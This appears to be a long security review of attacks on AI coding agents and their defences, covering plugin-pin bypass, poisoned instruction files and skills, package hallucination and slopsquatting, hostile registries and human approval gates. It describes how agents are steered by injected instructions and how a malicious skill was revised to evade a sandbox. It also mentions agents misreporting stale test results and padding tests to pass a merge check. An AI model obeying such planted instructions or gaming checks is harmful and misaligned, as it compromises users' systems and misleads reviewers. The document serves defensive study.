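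The news article *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the plugin, the agent must check which commit is in its working folder and stop if it differs from the pinned commit.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace moves the pin to a newer version, the agent repeats the faulty step and can pick up the attacker's code. An attacker targeting installed plugins has to wait for the next update of this kind, but may not have to wait in a pipeline, because a job on a fresh runner installs its plugins from scratch.

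The attack's main requirements are that the attacker controls the plugin's repository and, for every agent except Gemini CLI, that the site hosting it allows names that look like hashes. GitHub rejects such names, but Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers accept them.

AIR argues that the first requirement is realistic. In earlier research, it found that 134,000 agents had used skills (packaged instructions for agents) that others had hijacked by taking over their repositories. There were 925 such skills. AIR concludes that the two findings together prove the whole chain, but they come from separate studies, and using a hijacked skill doesn't mean that anyone had bypassed a pin on those agents. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw didn't affect, so it benefits if the problem looks large. There is little doubt about the flaw itself, since Anthropic and OpenAI both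 changed their products.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) checked AIR's account of those changes against the vendors' own pages on 27 September.

| Agent | Vendor's response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic fixed it in version 2.1.179, dated 16 June; the release notes don't mention the fix |
| Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.146.0; the public changelog mentions the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix found |
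| Gemini CLI | Google is retiring the product and won't patch it |

GitHub responded about Copilot that its platform blocks branches and tags that imitate commit hashes. According to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, the researchers objected that Copilot also supports repositories on other sites. GitHub's block protects plugins hosted on GitHub, but a user whose marketplace lists a plugin on Bitbucket still depends on a check that Copilot doesn't make.

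Google directs Gemini CLI users to its newer agent, Antigravity. Help Net Security describes Antigravity as having no plugin pinning of the kind this attack relies on. The attack therefore has no pin to bypass, but users also lack the assurance that a pin should provide.

Digital Matters found no CVE identifier for the flaw. Public databases use these identifiers to track vulnerabilities, so a scanner that relies on those databases would probably not warn a maintainer about an old version of Claude Code or Codex. Ferrybook's maintainers would have to check the version numbers themselves.

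These demonstrations show that the attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed. Repeating the Plugin4Shell attack would add little, because the missing check is ordinary software and an unpatched agent will probably install the wrong code whenever the conditions are met. How often real projects meet those conditions is unknown. NVIDIA's attack also depends on a model following instructions in a file, and its scenario covers one product and one very small program. A newer version of Codex might refuse, and measuring how often would take many runs across several projects.

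### How much configuration developers give to agents

A maintainer could try to prevent drift by forbidding agents to change configuration, but many developers want agents to make such changes. *Cuckoo Attack* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed users of AI code editors about six configuration tasks, mixed with seven unrelated ones to make the survey's purpose less obvious. Respondents rated their willingness to use an agent for each task from 0 to 10, where 10 meant they had already done so.

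Most respondents already used an agent, or were highly willing to use one, to set up a development environment from a project's README file (80%), create or change build files (74%) and update editor settings (73%). The paper reports 124 respondents in its main text but 112 in its appendix.

The survey also asked about automatic approval, which lets an agent act without confirmation at each step. Sixty-four respondents used it, and 49 of them understood the risks. Of those 49, 44 said they would or might keep using it. Explaining the risks more clearly may therefore do little to change users' behavior.

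The respondents came from professional networks and public forums, so they don't represent developers in general. The percentages also combine people who had delegated a task with people who only said they would. Someone who accepts an agent's help may still read the result. The researchers argue, plausibly, that developers rarely reopen a configuration file once it works, but the survey had no question about this.

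### What the defences catch and miss

In a pipeline where agents legitimately edit configuration, a defence has to tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. A harness can do this by hashing each file immediately before loading it and comparing the hash with the one the reviewers recorded. A check at the start of the job would have missed the file that NVIDIA's library wrote after the task had begun. The harness also has to reject files that have no recorded hash, or an attacker can add a new file instead of altering an existing one. The recorded hashes should come from the main branch, because a pull request that could change both a file and its recorded hash would pass the check.

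A hash check shows only whether a file has changed since it was reviewed. If a reviewer approved a file containing a malicious instruction, that file will pass every time. Hash checks also don't cover what a tool server returns, so the server can start sending hostile text while every hash still matches.

Maintainers can instead make instruction files read-only while the agent and the build are running. A package without administrator rights on the runner then can't overwrite AGENTS.md. But NVIDIA notes that these files can sit anywhere in a Codex environment, so if only the file at the top of the repository is locked, a package could still add another in a subfolder. Locking also blocks legitimate edits, such as an agent correcting the test instructions in AGENTS.md after the tests have changed. Ferrybook could have its coding agent propose such edits as text and let a maintainer apply them.

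A broader defence is to compare the whole current configuration with a reviewed baseline. The baseline can include token permissions, plugin commits, tool addresses and the exact model version as well as files. This comparison catches the forgotten permission, which the other two defences don't check. But somebody has to decide what the baseline includes and how often to compare. If Ferrybook compares once a night, it will miss a file that existed on a runner for only ten minutes.

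The table applies each defence to four cases. Its entries are inferences from how the attacks work, and a red team should test them.

| Change | Hash check at load | Read-only instruction files | Comparison with a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package writes AGENTS.md during a build | Catches it, if new files also fail the check | Prevent it, if packages can't create new files either | Catches it only if it runs before the runner is deleted |
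| Marketplace plugin differs from its pin | Catches it | Miss it | Catches it if it records the code actually installed |
| Tool server returns different text | Misses it | Miss it | Misses it if the address is unchanged |
| Provider replaces the model | Misses it | Miss it | Catches it if the provider reports exact versions |

### Scoring a drift test

A drift test needs more than a single success rate, because a change can fail to take effect, or take effect and be found later. A useful score includes whether the unauthorised change was made, whether the harness loaded it, whether anyone detected it, and how long detection took. The team also has to define "unauthorised" in advance, for example as any difference from the main branch that no maintainer approved.

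Suppose Ferrybook's red team publishes a harmless test package that tries to write an instruction file during the coding job. Ferrybook checks the hash of its main AGENTS.md at load time and compares the instruction files on all branches with the reviewed versions every night. The results are invented.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Valid runs | 30 |
| Unauthorised change made | 24 of 30 (80%) |
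| Change loaded by the harness | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| Change detected within seven days | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Median time to detection | 18 hours |

The hash check stopped four of the 24 changes, and two came too late in the job for the harness to read them. Of the 18 that the harness loaded, the nightly comparison found nine, because the agent had committed them to its branch. The other nine were in subfolders that the hash check didn't cover, and they disappeared with the runner. The attack success rate is 60% if loading counts as success, or 30% if the change must also go undetected for a week.

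The median is calculated over all 24 changes, with the 11 undetected ones counted as taking longer than seven days. Excluding those 11 would lower the median to six hours and make Ferrybook's monitoring look better than it is, because the hardest cases would not count. Even six hours may be too slow for Ferrybook because it merges small changes automatically, so the team should also report how many detections came before the merge and how many before the release.

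An agent can load a changed file without obeying it, as GPT-5.4 did in the GitInject experiments. The team can record whether the agent obeys the file as a further stage, but it should still report whether the file was loaded, because the next model might obey it. The team should also make some authorised changes and count how many the checks flag. If Ferrybook's monitoring raised an alarm at every authorised edit to AGENTS.md, the maintainers would soon stop reading the alarms.

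## Measurements of which packages agents choose and install

When Ferrybook's coding agent adds a package for handling dates, nobody has reviewed that package yet, so a hash check has nothing to compare it with. The agent has to get the package's name, source and version right, and an attacker can interfere with each of them.

### What the attacker has to control

| Attack | How it works | What the attacker needs |
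|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | A package has almost the same name as a popular one | A registry account |
| Slopsquatting | A package has a name that models invent | A registry account and some invented names |
| Dependency confusion | A package has the same name as a project's private package | A place on a source that the project already consults, and the private name |
| Registry redirection | The project's files send the package manager to another source | A package server and a way to change those files |
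| Vulnerable version pin | The project's files request an old version with a known flaw | A way to change those files |

The last attack needs no malicious package. The attacker gets the project to run code with a published flaw and exploits the flaw later.

Many companies keep private packages on their own server. In a dependency confusion attack, an outsider publishes a package on the public registry with the same name as a private one and a higher version number. A package manager that checks both places may then install the outsider's copy. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) describes a 2022 attack on users of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, in which a public package with the same name as an internal dependency stole login keys from people who ran the standard installation.

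### How often models invent package names

Spracklen and colleagues measured baseline rates of package hallucination in a study presented at USENIX Security 2025. They generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. Mynavi News reports that 440,445 of the roughly 2.23 million packages named, or 19.7%, were invented. These included 205,474 distinct names.

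Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 responses. About half the questions came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. In November 2026 he published a corrected version that replaces all his earlier figures, some of which other articles may still quote.

The table shows his results. The last column is calculated from the two before it and leaves out refusals, which include empty responses.

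| Model | Invented share of packages named | Responses with an invented package | Refusals | Same, without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% | 3.1% |

GPT-5.4-mini is the worst of the five models by the first measure and the best by the second, mainly because it refused almost a third of the questions. With refusals excluded, it ranks in the middle. Churilov ran it at its lowest reasoning setting to save money, which may have affected both its refusals and its errors.

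The best of these models does about as well as the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.59%. Commercial models have improved little on this measure, and DeepSeek, the one open model here, now has a rate similar to theirs. Smaller open models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average of 24.7% for Python across eight models. One of them, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, invented almost half of the packages it named.

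Churilov's rates could be too low, because Spracklen and colleagues published the questions in January 2025 and the newer models may have trained on them. Churilov also tested only models answering from memory. An agent that can search the web or query the registry might do better.

### How a live registry check lowered the figures

Churilov first checked whether packages existed by comparing their names with a list from 2025. For the November version, he queried the live registries, PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. He checked each name by two methods in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, and counted it as absent only if all four checks failed to find it. He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's response, so that a name registered after the model invented it still counted as invented.

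The date comparison matters because a slopsquatting attacker creates the missing package. A researcher who checked only whether the name exists today would count the attacker's package as a correct answer.

The rates fell by about a fifth for every model, but the live lookup caused only part of the drop. The breakdown below totals Churilov's corrections for the five models.

| Reason for removing a mention | Mentions | Share of the correction |
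|---|---|---|
| Correct import name of a real package | 906 | 57% |
| Name that the registry would reject | 305 | 19% |
| Package already existed | 299 | 19% |
| Status unknown, or other | 82 | 5% |

The largest group arises because Python developers often install a package under one name and import it under another. For example, they install PyYAML but import it as `yaml`. The earlier versions counted many such imports as invented names although the code was correct. Churilov now excludes them unless the model also used the name in an installation command, which would fetch whatever package has exactly that name. His list of import names covers only about 1,157 common cases, so some false positives probably remain.

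Modules that come with the language can cause a similar error because they don't need to be installed and may be missing from the registry. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, the average hallucination rate for Python was 24.7%, but it would have been 32.3% if the researchers had counted these modules as hallucinations. Churilov found no such modules among his candidates. Hallucination rates are not comparable between studies that handle these names differently.

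### What happens to the invented names

The five models invented 2,282 distinct package names, including 104 that all five invented. Those 104 are under 5% of the names but account for 2,699 of the 6,363 mentions of invented names, or 42%. An attacker can therefore target a few names and reach users of several companies' models. Finding these names is cheap, since Churilov estimates that his model calls cost $1,160.

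An attacker could not register all 104 invented names. Four are in a section of npm where only the owner can publish, and PyPI's rules block some others. PyPI's security team found that 41 names on Churilov's earlier list were open to registration, but he has not repeated that count for the new list. Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character, so slopsquatting and typosquatting overlap. A defence against lookalike names would therefore catch many of the most common invented names.

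Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or 1.1%. One of those packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov looked inside only one other and found it empty. For most of the rest he read only the registry's records, which don't show whether a name was registered by an attacker or by a researcher reserving it.

He also has some evidence on whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. On 30 April 2026, a day after privately reporting his list of shared names, he put it in a public repository by mistake. By November, one of the 104 published names had an owner, compared with 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. A narrower comparison of similar names rules out an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But he knows of only 20 downloads and one copy of the exposed files, so few attackers may have seen the list, and a widely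 read one could have a larger effect.

At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries removed before the tests. This doesn't show that the attackers got those names from a model, since some may have been ordinary typosquats. npm has put its own placeholder packages under 13 of the 23 names, which keeps the attackers from simply taking them back.

An invented name can also spread through copying. In October 2025, a public repository received 47 agent skills written by a language model. At least two of them contained instructions to run a tool called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The model had apparently combined the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, found the name in 237 GitHub repositories. Almost all were direct copies of the first repository,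 so the count does not measure how often models make this mistake.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name himself on 14 January 2026 and published an empty package under it. The package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal for automated scanners and mirrors, and 12 over the next five days. He attributes the later downloads to agents following the skills. That is plausible, but one can't tell from a download count whether an agent, a person or another scanner fetched the package. Nobody was harmed, and the name is now a safe placeholder.

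### Why a hallucination rate is not an attack success rate

For slopsquatting to succeed, the model has to suggest a made-up package name, an attacker has to have registered that name, the agent has to install the package, and the package's code has to run and do the intended harm. A hallucination rate measures only the first step. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails.

Churilov's counts give a rough idea of the second step. Across the five models, about 4.4% of all packages named were invented, and 42% of these came from the 104 shared names. An attacker who registered all 104 would therefore control about 1.9% of the packages the models named. Registries would refuse some of the names, which lowers that figure, and an agent would still have to install the rest. The attacker would do far better against a task that regularly produces one of the names than against an average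 task.

In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked models how to download a GitHub repository, giving only its name, so the models had to supply the owner's account themselves. For ten popular repositories created in 2025, six models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers. For five much older repositories, the rate was 0.9%, probably because the models had seen them in training. Only 27% of the answers for the recent repositories named an account that an attacker could register. Most of the others named accounts that already existed or obvious placeholders.

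Spira and colleagues then registered the account name that models most often invented for another popular project. There they put a script that imitates credential theft and instructions telling the agent to run it. This makes the attack an indirect prompt injection delivered through an invented name. They asked each product 20 times to download the project.

| Product and model | Downloaded the attacker's repository | Ran the script | Overall success |
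|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Cursor CLI, Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 | 20% |
| Windsurf, SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat, GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 | 35% |
| Cline, KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 | 45% |

Cursor CLI downloaded the wrong repository more than twice as often as Copilot Chat but ran the script slightly less often, so the two measures rank the tools in opposite orders. With 20 trials each, the overall difference between these two tools could easily be chance. The test also used one repository that suited the attack, so the rates are not averages for all projects.

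Web search made the biggest difference. In a further experiment with Cursor CLI, the agent gave the correct repository in 93.4% of cases when it searched first, and in 4 of 442 cases (0.9%) when it did not. Whether it searched depended on the model and on how the user phrased the request. When asked directly to download the repository, Gemini and GPT models searched almost every time, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. When asked to print the command instead, Claude searched in 80% of runs. A maintainer may therefore learn little about an agent with search from a hallucination rate measured without it.

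These results are about repositories, and agents may behave differently with packages. In a small control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used Celery, a well-known Python package, without naming it in its documentation. All seven models gave the right name every time. Well-known packages are easier to identify, but the test shows that an agent reading a real project can have better clues than a model answering a short question.

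An attack can also succeed without affecting the hallucination rate. If a file redirects the package manager to a hostile server, the pipeline will install the attacker's copy even if the model names the right package.

### Steering an agent towards a chosen package

An attacker who can edit an agent's instructions can steer the model towards a chosen package without waiting for it to invent a useful name. Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) call this Dependency Steering in *Trust Me, Import This*. The attacker publishes a skill that appears to give ordinary coding advice but leads the model to use the attacker's package. The equivalent in Ferrybook would be a poisoned AGENTS.md.

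They measure the attack with a targeted hallucination rate (THR), which is the average probability that the attacker's package appears in a response:

THR(S) = (1/|Q|) × Σ Pr[P ∈ Deps(M(S, q))], summed over every q in Q

Here S is the skill, Q is a set of ordinary programming requests and M(S, q) is the model's response to request q with the skill loaded. Deps lists the packages in the response, and P is the attacker's package. An import line counts, even though it installs nothing.

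The THR ranged from 21% to 100% across five models and four sets of requests. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, the largest with 32 billion parameters. All are open models and small compared with those in commercial coding agents. The largest Qwen model was the most vulnerable on most sets. The results can't be applied to current Claude or GPT models, which may be less willing to follow a dubious skill or may follow it more faithfully.

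These rates are also upper bounds. The software that searched for effective wording scored it only on whether the package appeared, not on whether the skill looked suspicious, and could write the package's name in plain text. In a separate test with six levels of concealment, the two most obscure levels reduced the rate to zero. "Hallucination" is slightly misleading here, because a model that repeats a name from its instructions hasn't invented anything.

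Two static scanners missed the malicious skills, and a third rated them low risk. One of four tools that use language models or agents detected them, as did a commercial sandbox that runs the skill and monitors its behavior. After the researchers used the sandbox's feedback to revise the skill, the sandbox's verdict fell from malicious to suspicious, while the THR on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was still 65.5%.

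### Whether production agents catch planted packages

Bagmar and Saraf tested agents that developers use. They wrote small Python projects with an attack in the README, a dependency list or a build file, and told each agent to set up the project and install what it needed. The request contained no security advice. They tested nine combinations of four harnesses and seven models, counting Cursor's automatic mode as one model.

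The researchers counted an attack as caught if the agent avoided or flagged the package before installing it. A later warning counted as a failure because a package can run code during installation. The researchers didn't register packages under the misspelled names, so in those tests they counted a failure as soon as the agent ran the installation command. This is a fair measure of the agent's choice, but nothing harmful ran in those tests.

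The table shows how many attacks each combination caught. "Altered punctuation" means a real package name with its punctuation changed, such as a missing hyphen. "Cover story" means a misspelled name with an innocent explanation. Counts in these two columns are out of 30 runs, three for each of ten packages. Counts in the other columns are out of 10 runs of one project.

| Harness and model | Altered punctuation | Cover story | Dependency confusion | Local registry | External registry | Source hidden in a file |
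|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 19 | 18 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 23 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot CLI, Opus 4.8 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 3 |
| Copilot CLI, Sonnet 4.6 | 25 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.5 | 29 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.3-codex | 29 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
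| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 30 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cursor, automatic choice | 2 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents were good at spotting wrong package names. The four tests included two kinds of plain misspelling, which almost never fooled them. Across all four, agents tried to install the attacker's package in 91 of 1,080 runs (8.4%), and Cursor accounted for 46 of the 91. In 68 cases, the agent noticed the problem after running the command.

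Agents were much worse at spotting a wrong source. In the last three columns, they caught 72 of 270 attacks, so 73% succeeded. Bagmar and Saraf suggest that this is because models have read many security warnings about misspelled packages, whereas adding a second package source is routine in company projects. A red team that tested Ferrybook's coding agent only with misspellings would get a low attack success rate and miss the agent's main weakness.

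The same model often behaved differently in another harness. Opus 4.8 caught the local registry in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in nine of 30 in a larger repeat with Copilot CLI. Sonnet 4.6 missed the external registry every time in Claude Code and caught it every time in Copilot CLI. Neither harness is safer overall. The researchers attribute the differences to a pause before commands in Claude Code and security advice in Copilot CLI's system prompt. Switching harnesses changes both of these and much else at once, so the experiment provides stronger evidence that behavior differs than of what causes the difference.

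When Opus 4.8 refused the local registry, it had first downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that looked for credentials. A package that hid its harmful code better might have passed this inspection.

Bagmar and Saraf pinned ten popular packages to versions with published flaws, and agents installed them in all 270 runs. Opus 4.8 warned the user afterwards in 28 of 30 runs in Claude Code and 15 of 30 in Copilot CLI. A warning after installation is more useful here than with malware, because the flaw does nothing until someone exploits it, and Ferrybook could still fix the version before the release. It is also debatable whether installing exactly what a project requests is a failure of the agent. Bagmar and Saraf did not test people on the same tasks, but they cite an analysis of 117,062 dependency changes in which agents chose known-vulnerable versions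 in 2.46% of cases and people in 1.64%.

Every combination Bagmar and Saraf tested refused to install a package that an error message recommended, which seems to contradict the benchmark experiments with error messages. Fu and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini in Codex installed an untrusted package in 93.3% of runs after such a message. The model and product line were the same, so the difference probably lies in the set-up. In Bagmar and Saraf's project, the message was in the source code, the dependency list didn't mention the package, and an existing module made it unnecessary. Fu and colleagues sent their message from a live service in reply to the agent's own request, and their agents had less evidence against the package.

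Security advice in the prompt helped only with the risk it named. Detailed advice about package sources raised the three Codex models' detection of the hidden source from 0% to 93%, but they still installed a vulnerable version every time. In a test with Sonnet 4.6, advice about versions raised detection of the vulnerable version from two of ten runs to all ten. Models can apparently recognise these problems but don't look for them during routine set-up.

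### What each defence can stop

The table shows what four common defences should do against each attack. The entries follow from how the defences work, and the studies above did not test lockfiles or approved-name lists with agents.

| Attack | Lockfile with hashes | List of approved names | Minimum package age | Existence check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typosquatting | Protects packages already chosen | Stops it | Stops recent packages | Misses it |
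| Slopsquatting | Protects packages already chosen | Stops it | Stops recent packages | Works until someone registers the name |
| Dependency confusion | Stops a later swap | Misses it, unless each name has a fixed source | Stops recent packages, if the dates are honest | Misses it |
| Registry redirection | Stops a later swap | Misses it, unless each name has a fixed source | Unreliable, since the attacker's server supplies the dates | Misses it |
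| Vulnerable version pin | Preserves it | Misses it, unless the list covers versions | Misses it | Misses it |

A lockfile protects a project only if the pipeline installs exactly what the file lists and stops when a hash differs. Ferrybook's coding agent can update the lockfile, so the maintainers could restrict it to proposing new entries for a person to approve.

An approved list is the strongest of the four against bad names, but it takes time because somebody has to assess each new package before the agent can use it. Ferrybook needs few packages and could manage this. A large company might have to approve dozens a week, and hurried reviewers could start accepting plausible names. The list should also specify the source of every package, because agents judged sources badly.

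An age rule blocks packages or versions published recently, for example in the last 30 days, to give other people time to discover malware. It would have helped in 2026, when attackers published malicious versions of the package LiteLLM that had over 119,000 downloads in under three hours. But a model may keep suggesting the same name for months, so a slopsquatter can register it and leave the package harmless until the rule no longer applies. If the rule also covers new versions of old packages, the attacker has to wait again after adding the malicious code, but security fixes are delayed too unless the maintainers make exceptions.

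Checking that a package exists protects least against an attacker who has already registered the name. In *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) build such a check into the model's text generation. When the model writes a package name in an installation command, their software blocks any token that can't lead to a name on a given list, so the model can only complete listed names. This reduced invented packages to zero for five models and added 0.05 to 0.3 seconds per response.

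The method guarantees only that a package is on the list, so its protection depends on what the list contains. A list taken from today's registry includes whatever attackers have published so far. An older copy, or one that maintainers have checked, would exclude later registrations. A model that starts on a wrong name may still end up with a real package other than the right one. The method also requires control over how the model picks its tokens, which most users of commercial models don't have.

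Other methods reduce the number of invented package names but don't eliminate them. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses*, giving models a selection of real package names lowered the average rate of invented names for Python from 24.7% to 11.5%. In an earlier experiment cited in the PackMonitor paper, asking CodeLlama to check its own answers lowered its rate only from 26.28% to 25.51%. Further training worked better, with a rate as low as 2.66% for one model, but it made models worse at writing code.

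Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program for Claude Code that inspects each installation command before it runs. It compares package names with those of popular packages, checks that each package exists and is at least 30 days old, looks for unfamiliar sources, opens dependency lists to find hidden ones, and looks up known flaws. It stopped ten of the 11 attacks they tried. It missed the error message that recommended a real package from the normal registry, but every model had refused that attack without the program's help, so the program and the models each stop some attacks that the other misses.

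That score probably overstates how well the program works, because they designed it with these attacks in mind. The program can't inspect installations that don't name packages on the command line, so an attacker who knows about it could use one of those. Its name and source checks mistakenly flagged only five of the 1,000 most popular Python packages, but popular packages are an easy test. That figure also leaves out the age rule, which would hold back every legitimate new package. Ferrybook could avoid the command-line gap by checking the full set of packages that the package manager has selected, just before it installs them.

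## Tests of human approval and merge controls

Several of the defences suggested for Ferrybook end with a person approving something, such as a new package, an edit to AGENTS.md or a release. Approval can fail because it doesn't cover what the pipeline then does, or because the person approves without looking. Software can fix much of the first problem, but the second depends on how many requests people get and what information the requests include.

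### What a valid approval has to fix

An approval is a record that a later check compares with what is about to run, so the check can enforce only what the record contains. The record for a Ferrybook release needs five parts.

| Part | Ferrybook's record | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved | A named maintainer who didn't write the change | An agent approves its own work |
| Content | The exact commit | A change that merges an hour later goes out too |
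| Action | Publish version 4.2 to the registry | Another job reuses the approval |
| Effects | The files in the package and the permissions of the job's token | The job publishes more than the maintainer saw |
| Duration | 24 hours, or until the content changes | Last month's approval covers today's release |

The effects of an approved file are the hardest part of an approval to record, because they can depend on other files. Suppose a maintainer approves the workflow file release.yml and the pipeline stores its hash. The workflow runs a packaging script, which reads a list of files to include in the package. If somebody adds a file to that list after the approval, the hash of release.yml still matches, so the check passes and users install a file that the maintainer never saw.

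The simplest repair is to approve one commit and run exactly that commit. Hossen (2026) recommends this in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* wherever a pipeline can do it, and Ferrybook's releases can. It doesn't work for a standing approval, such as permission for the coding agent to run a certain command for the next month, because even correcting a typo would create a new commit and end the approval. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Hossen cites, use the term "approval laundering" when a record names a command but omits further effects that the command triggers.

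### Approving everything a run reads

For standing approvals, Hossen proposes covering every repository file that can decide the outcome. He calls these files the authority set, written A(R, t) for a task t in a repository R. An approval that covers a set of files S is

sound if S ⊇ A(R, t), and exact if S = A(R, t)

A sound approval covers every file that the task's configuration tells the task to read. An exact approval also leaves out irrelevant files, so unrelated edits don't invalidate it. The checker hashes each covered file, combines the paths and hashes into one final hash, and repeats the calculation just before the run. If a tool loads a whole folder, the checker also records the folder's list of files, so that adding a file changes the result. For Ferrybook's release, the approval would cover release.yml, the packaging script and the list.

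Hossen examined 5,251 past commits in 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 changed a file in the authority set, and 296 of the 542 (54.6%) did not change the approved file. A check on that file alone would have accepted all 296, none of which involved an attacker.

The finding that such changes are routine is more reliable than the exact figure of 54.6%, which isn't an estimate for software projects in general. Hossen searched for repositories whose workflows rely on other files, and one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits. Without it, the share falls to 43.6%. He also counted any change to a file's bytes, including edited comments that didn't affect the outcome.

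The wider check leads to more approval requests. Across all 20 repositories, a standing approval would have lapsed on about one commit in ten, compared with one in 21 for a check on the approved file alone. The share of commits affected varied widely, from 20 of 1,034 in projects with separate policy files to 131 of 277 in projects whose workflows use steps defined in the same repository.

A harness could ask the agent to list the files, since the agent has already read the repository. Hossen tested this with Codex and Claude Code on four tasks. The agents calculated the final hash correctly in 61 of 62 runs and listed every necessary file in 59, but only 24 lists were exact. For one task that used Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from text files, 16 runs produced five different sets of files. Two of Claude Code's records left out all 42 Terraform files, and nothing in the records'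 format revealed the omission. Hossen therefore recommends treating the agent's list as a proposal and taking the actual list from the deployment tool or from a reviewed list in the repository.

He also edited local copies of two of the public projects after a simulated approval. In one, the edit lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. The check on the approved file accepted the edit, but the check on the full set rejected it. These tests demonstrate the rule working as designed, but nobody has yet reported how the method performs in a live pipeline or whether maintainers would accept the extra requests. The method covers only files in the repository, so changes to a package registry, runner image or outside tool server would need their own controls.

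### Evidence that expires when the code changes

Hossen's check governs what runs after an approval. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) addresses the earlier decision of whether a change has enough evidence to merge. An agent may report that all tests pass even though the tests ran before its last edit. Assay ties each such claim to the code it covers and everything that code imports.

For a module m that imports modules d₁ to dₖ, the calculation is in essence

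h\*(m) = H(h(m), h\*(d₁), …, h\*(dₖ))

where h(m) is the hash of the module's own files and H is a hash function. Modules that import each other share one value. If Ferrybook's timetable reader imports its date module, an edit to the date module changes h\* for both, and an old test result for the reader expires. An edit to an unrelated map module leaves the result valid.

Before a merge, Assay works out which modules the change can affect and how much evidence they need. A small change may need only passing tests, while a change to a module that much of the project depends on also needs a human's approval. Assay's merge gate then checks that the evidence is current and signed, and that someone other than its author accepted it. The gate doesn't use a language model, so injected text can't make it allow a merge. It also blocks the merge if fewer tests ran than before, unless a human has approved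 the reduction.

To compare ways of tying claims to code, Tiwari and colleagues made random edits to four modules at a time in five public repositories. Tying each claim to the whole repository made every claim expire. Tying it to one module's own files missed between 23% and 68% of the claims that should have expired. Assay's method misses none if the import graph is complete. It made between 7.9% and 81.9% of claims expire, with more expiring when a project's modules depend closely on each other, so it saves little in those projects.

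They also ran 12 scripted scenarios on a small Python project. Assay passed the three honest ones and blocked the other nine. In one of the nine, the script broke the code and substituted a placeholder for the test that would have caught the fault, and a careless reviewer accepted the result. The gate blocked the merge because the number of tests had fallen. An agent could presumably pass this check by adding enough trivial tests to keep the number up.

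The nine blocked scenarios don't amount to a success rate of 100%, because the same people wrote the scenarios and the checks, and no language model took part. Assay finds imports in most languages by matching text patterns, so it can miss a dependency and keep a claim that should have expired. It also can't judge whether a set of tests is any good, and an agent that can read the signing key can forge the evidence. Because Assay follows imports in source code, it would probably not connect release.yml with Ferrybook's packaging list, so Ferrybook would also need something like Hossen's check.

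### How closely people look

Both methods assume that the person approving has understood the request. The available data on permission prompts are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts they see in Claude Code. Anthropic's older post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Neither figure proves carelessness, since a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands.

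In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that judges each action in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

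Anthropic published these results to justify making the automatic reviewer the default, and the testers worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Developers guarding their own credentials might do better, but even if they caught several times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss many.

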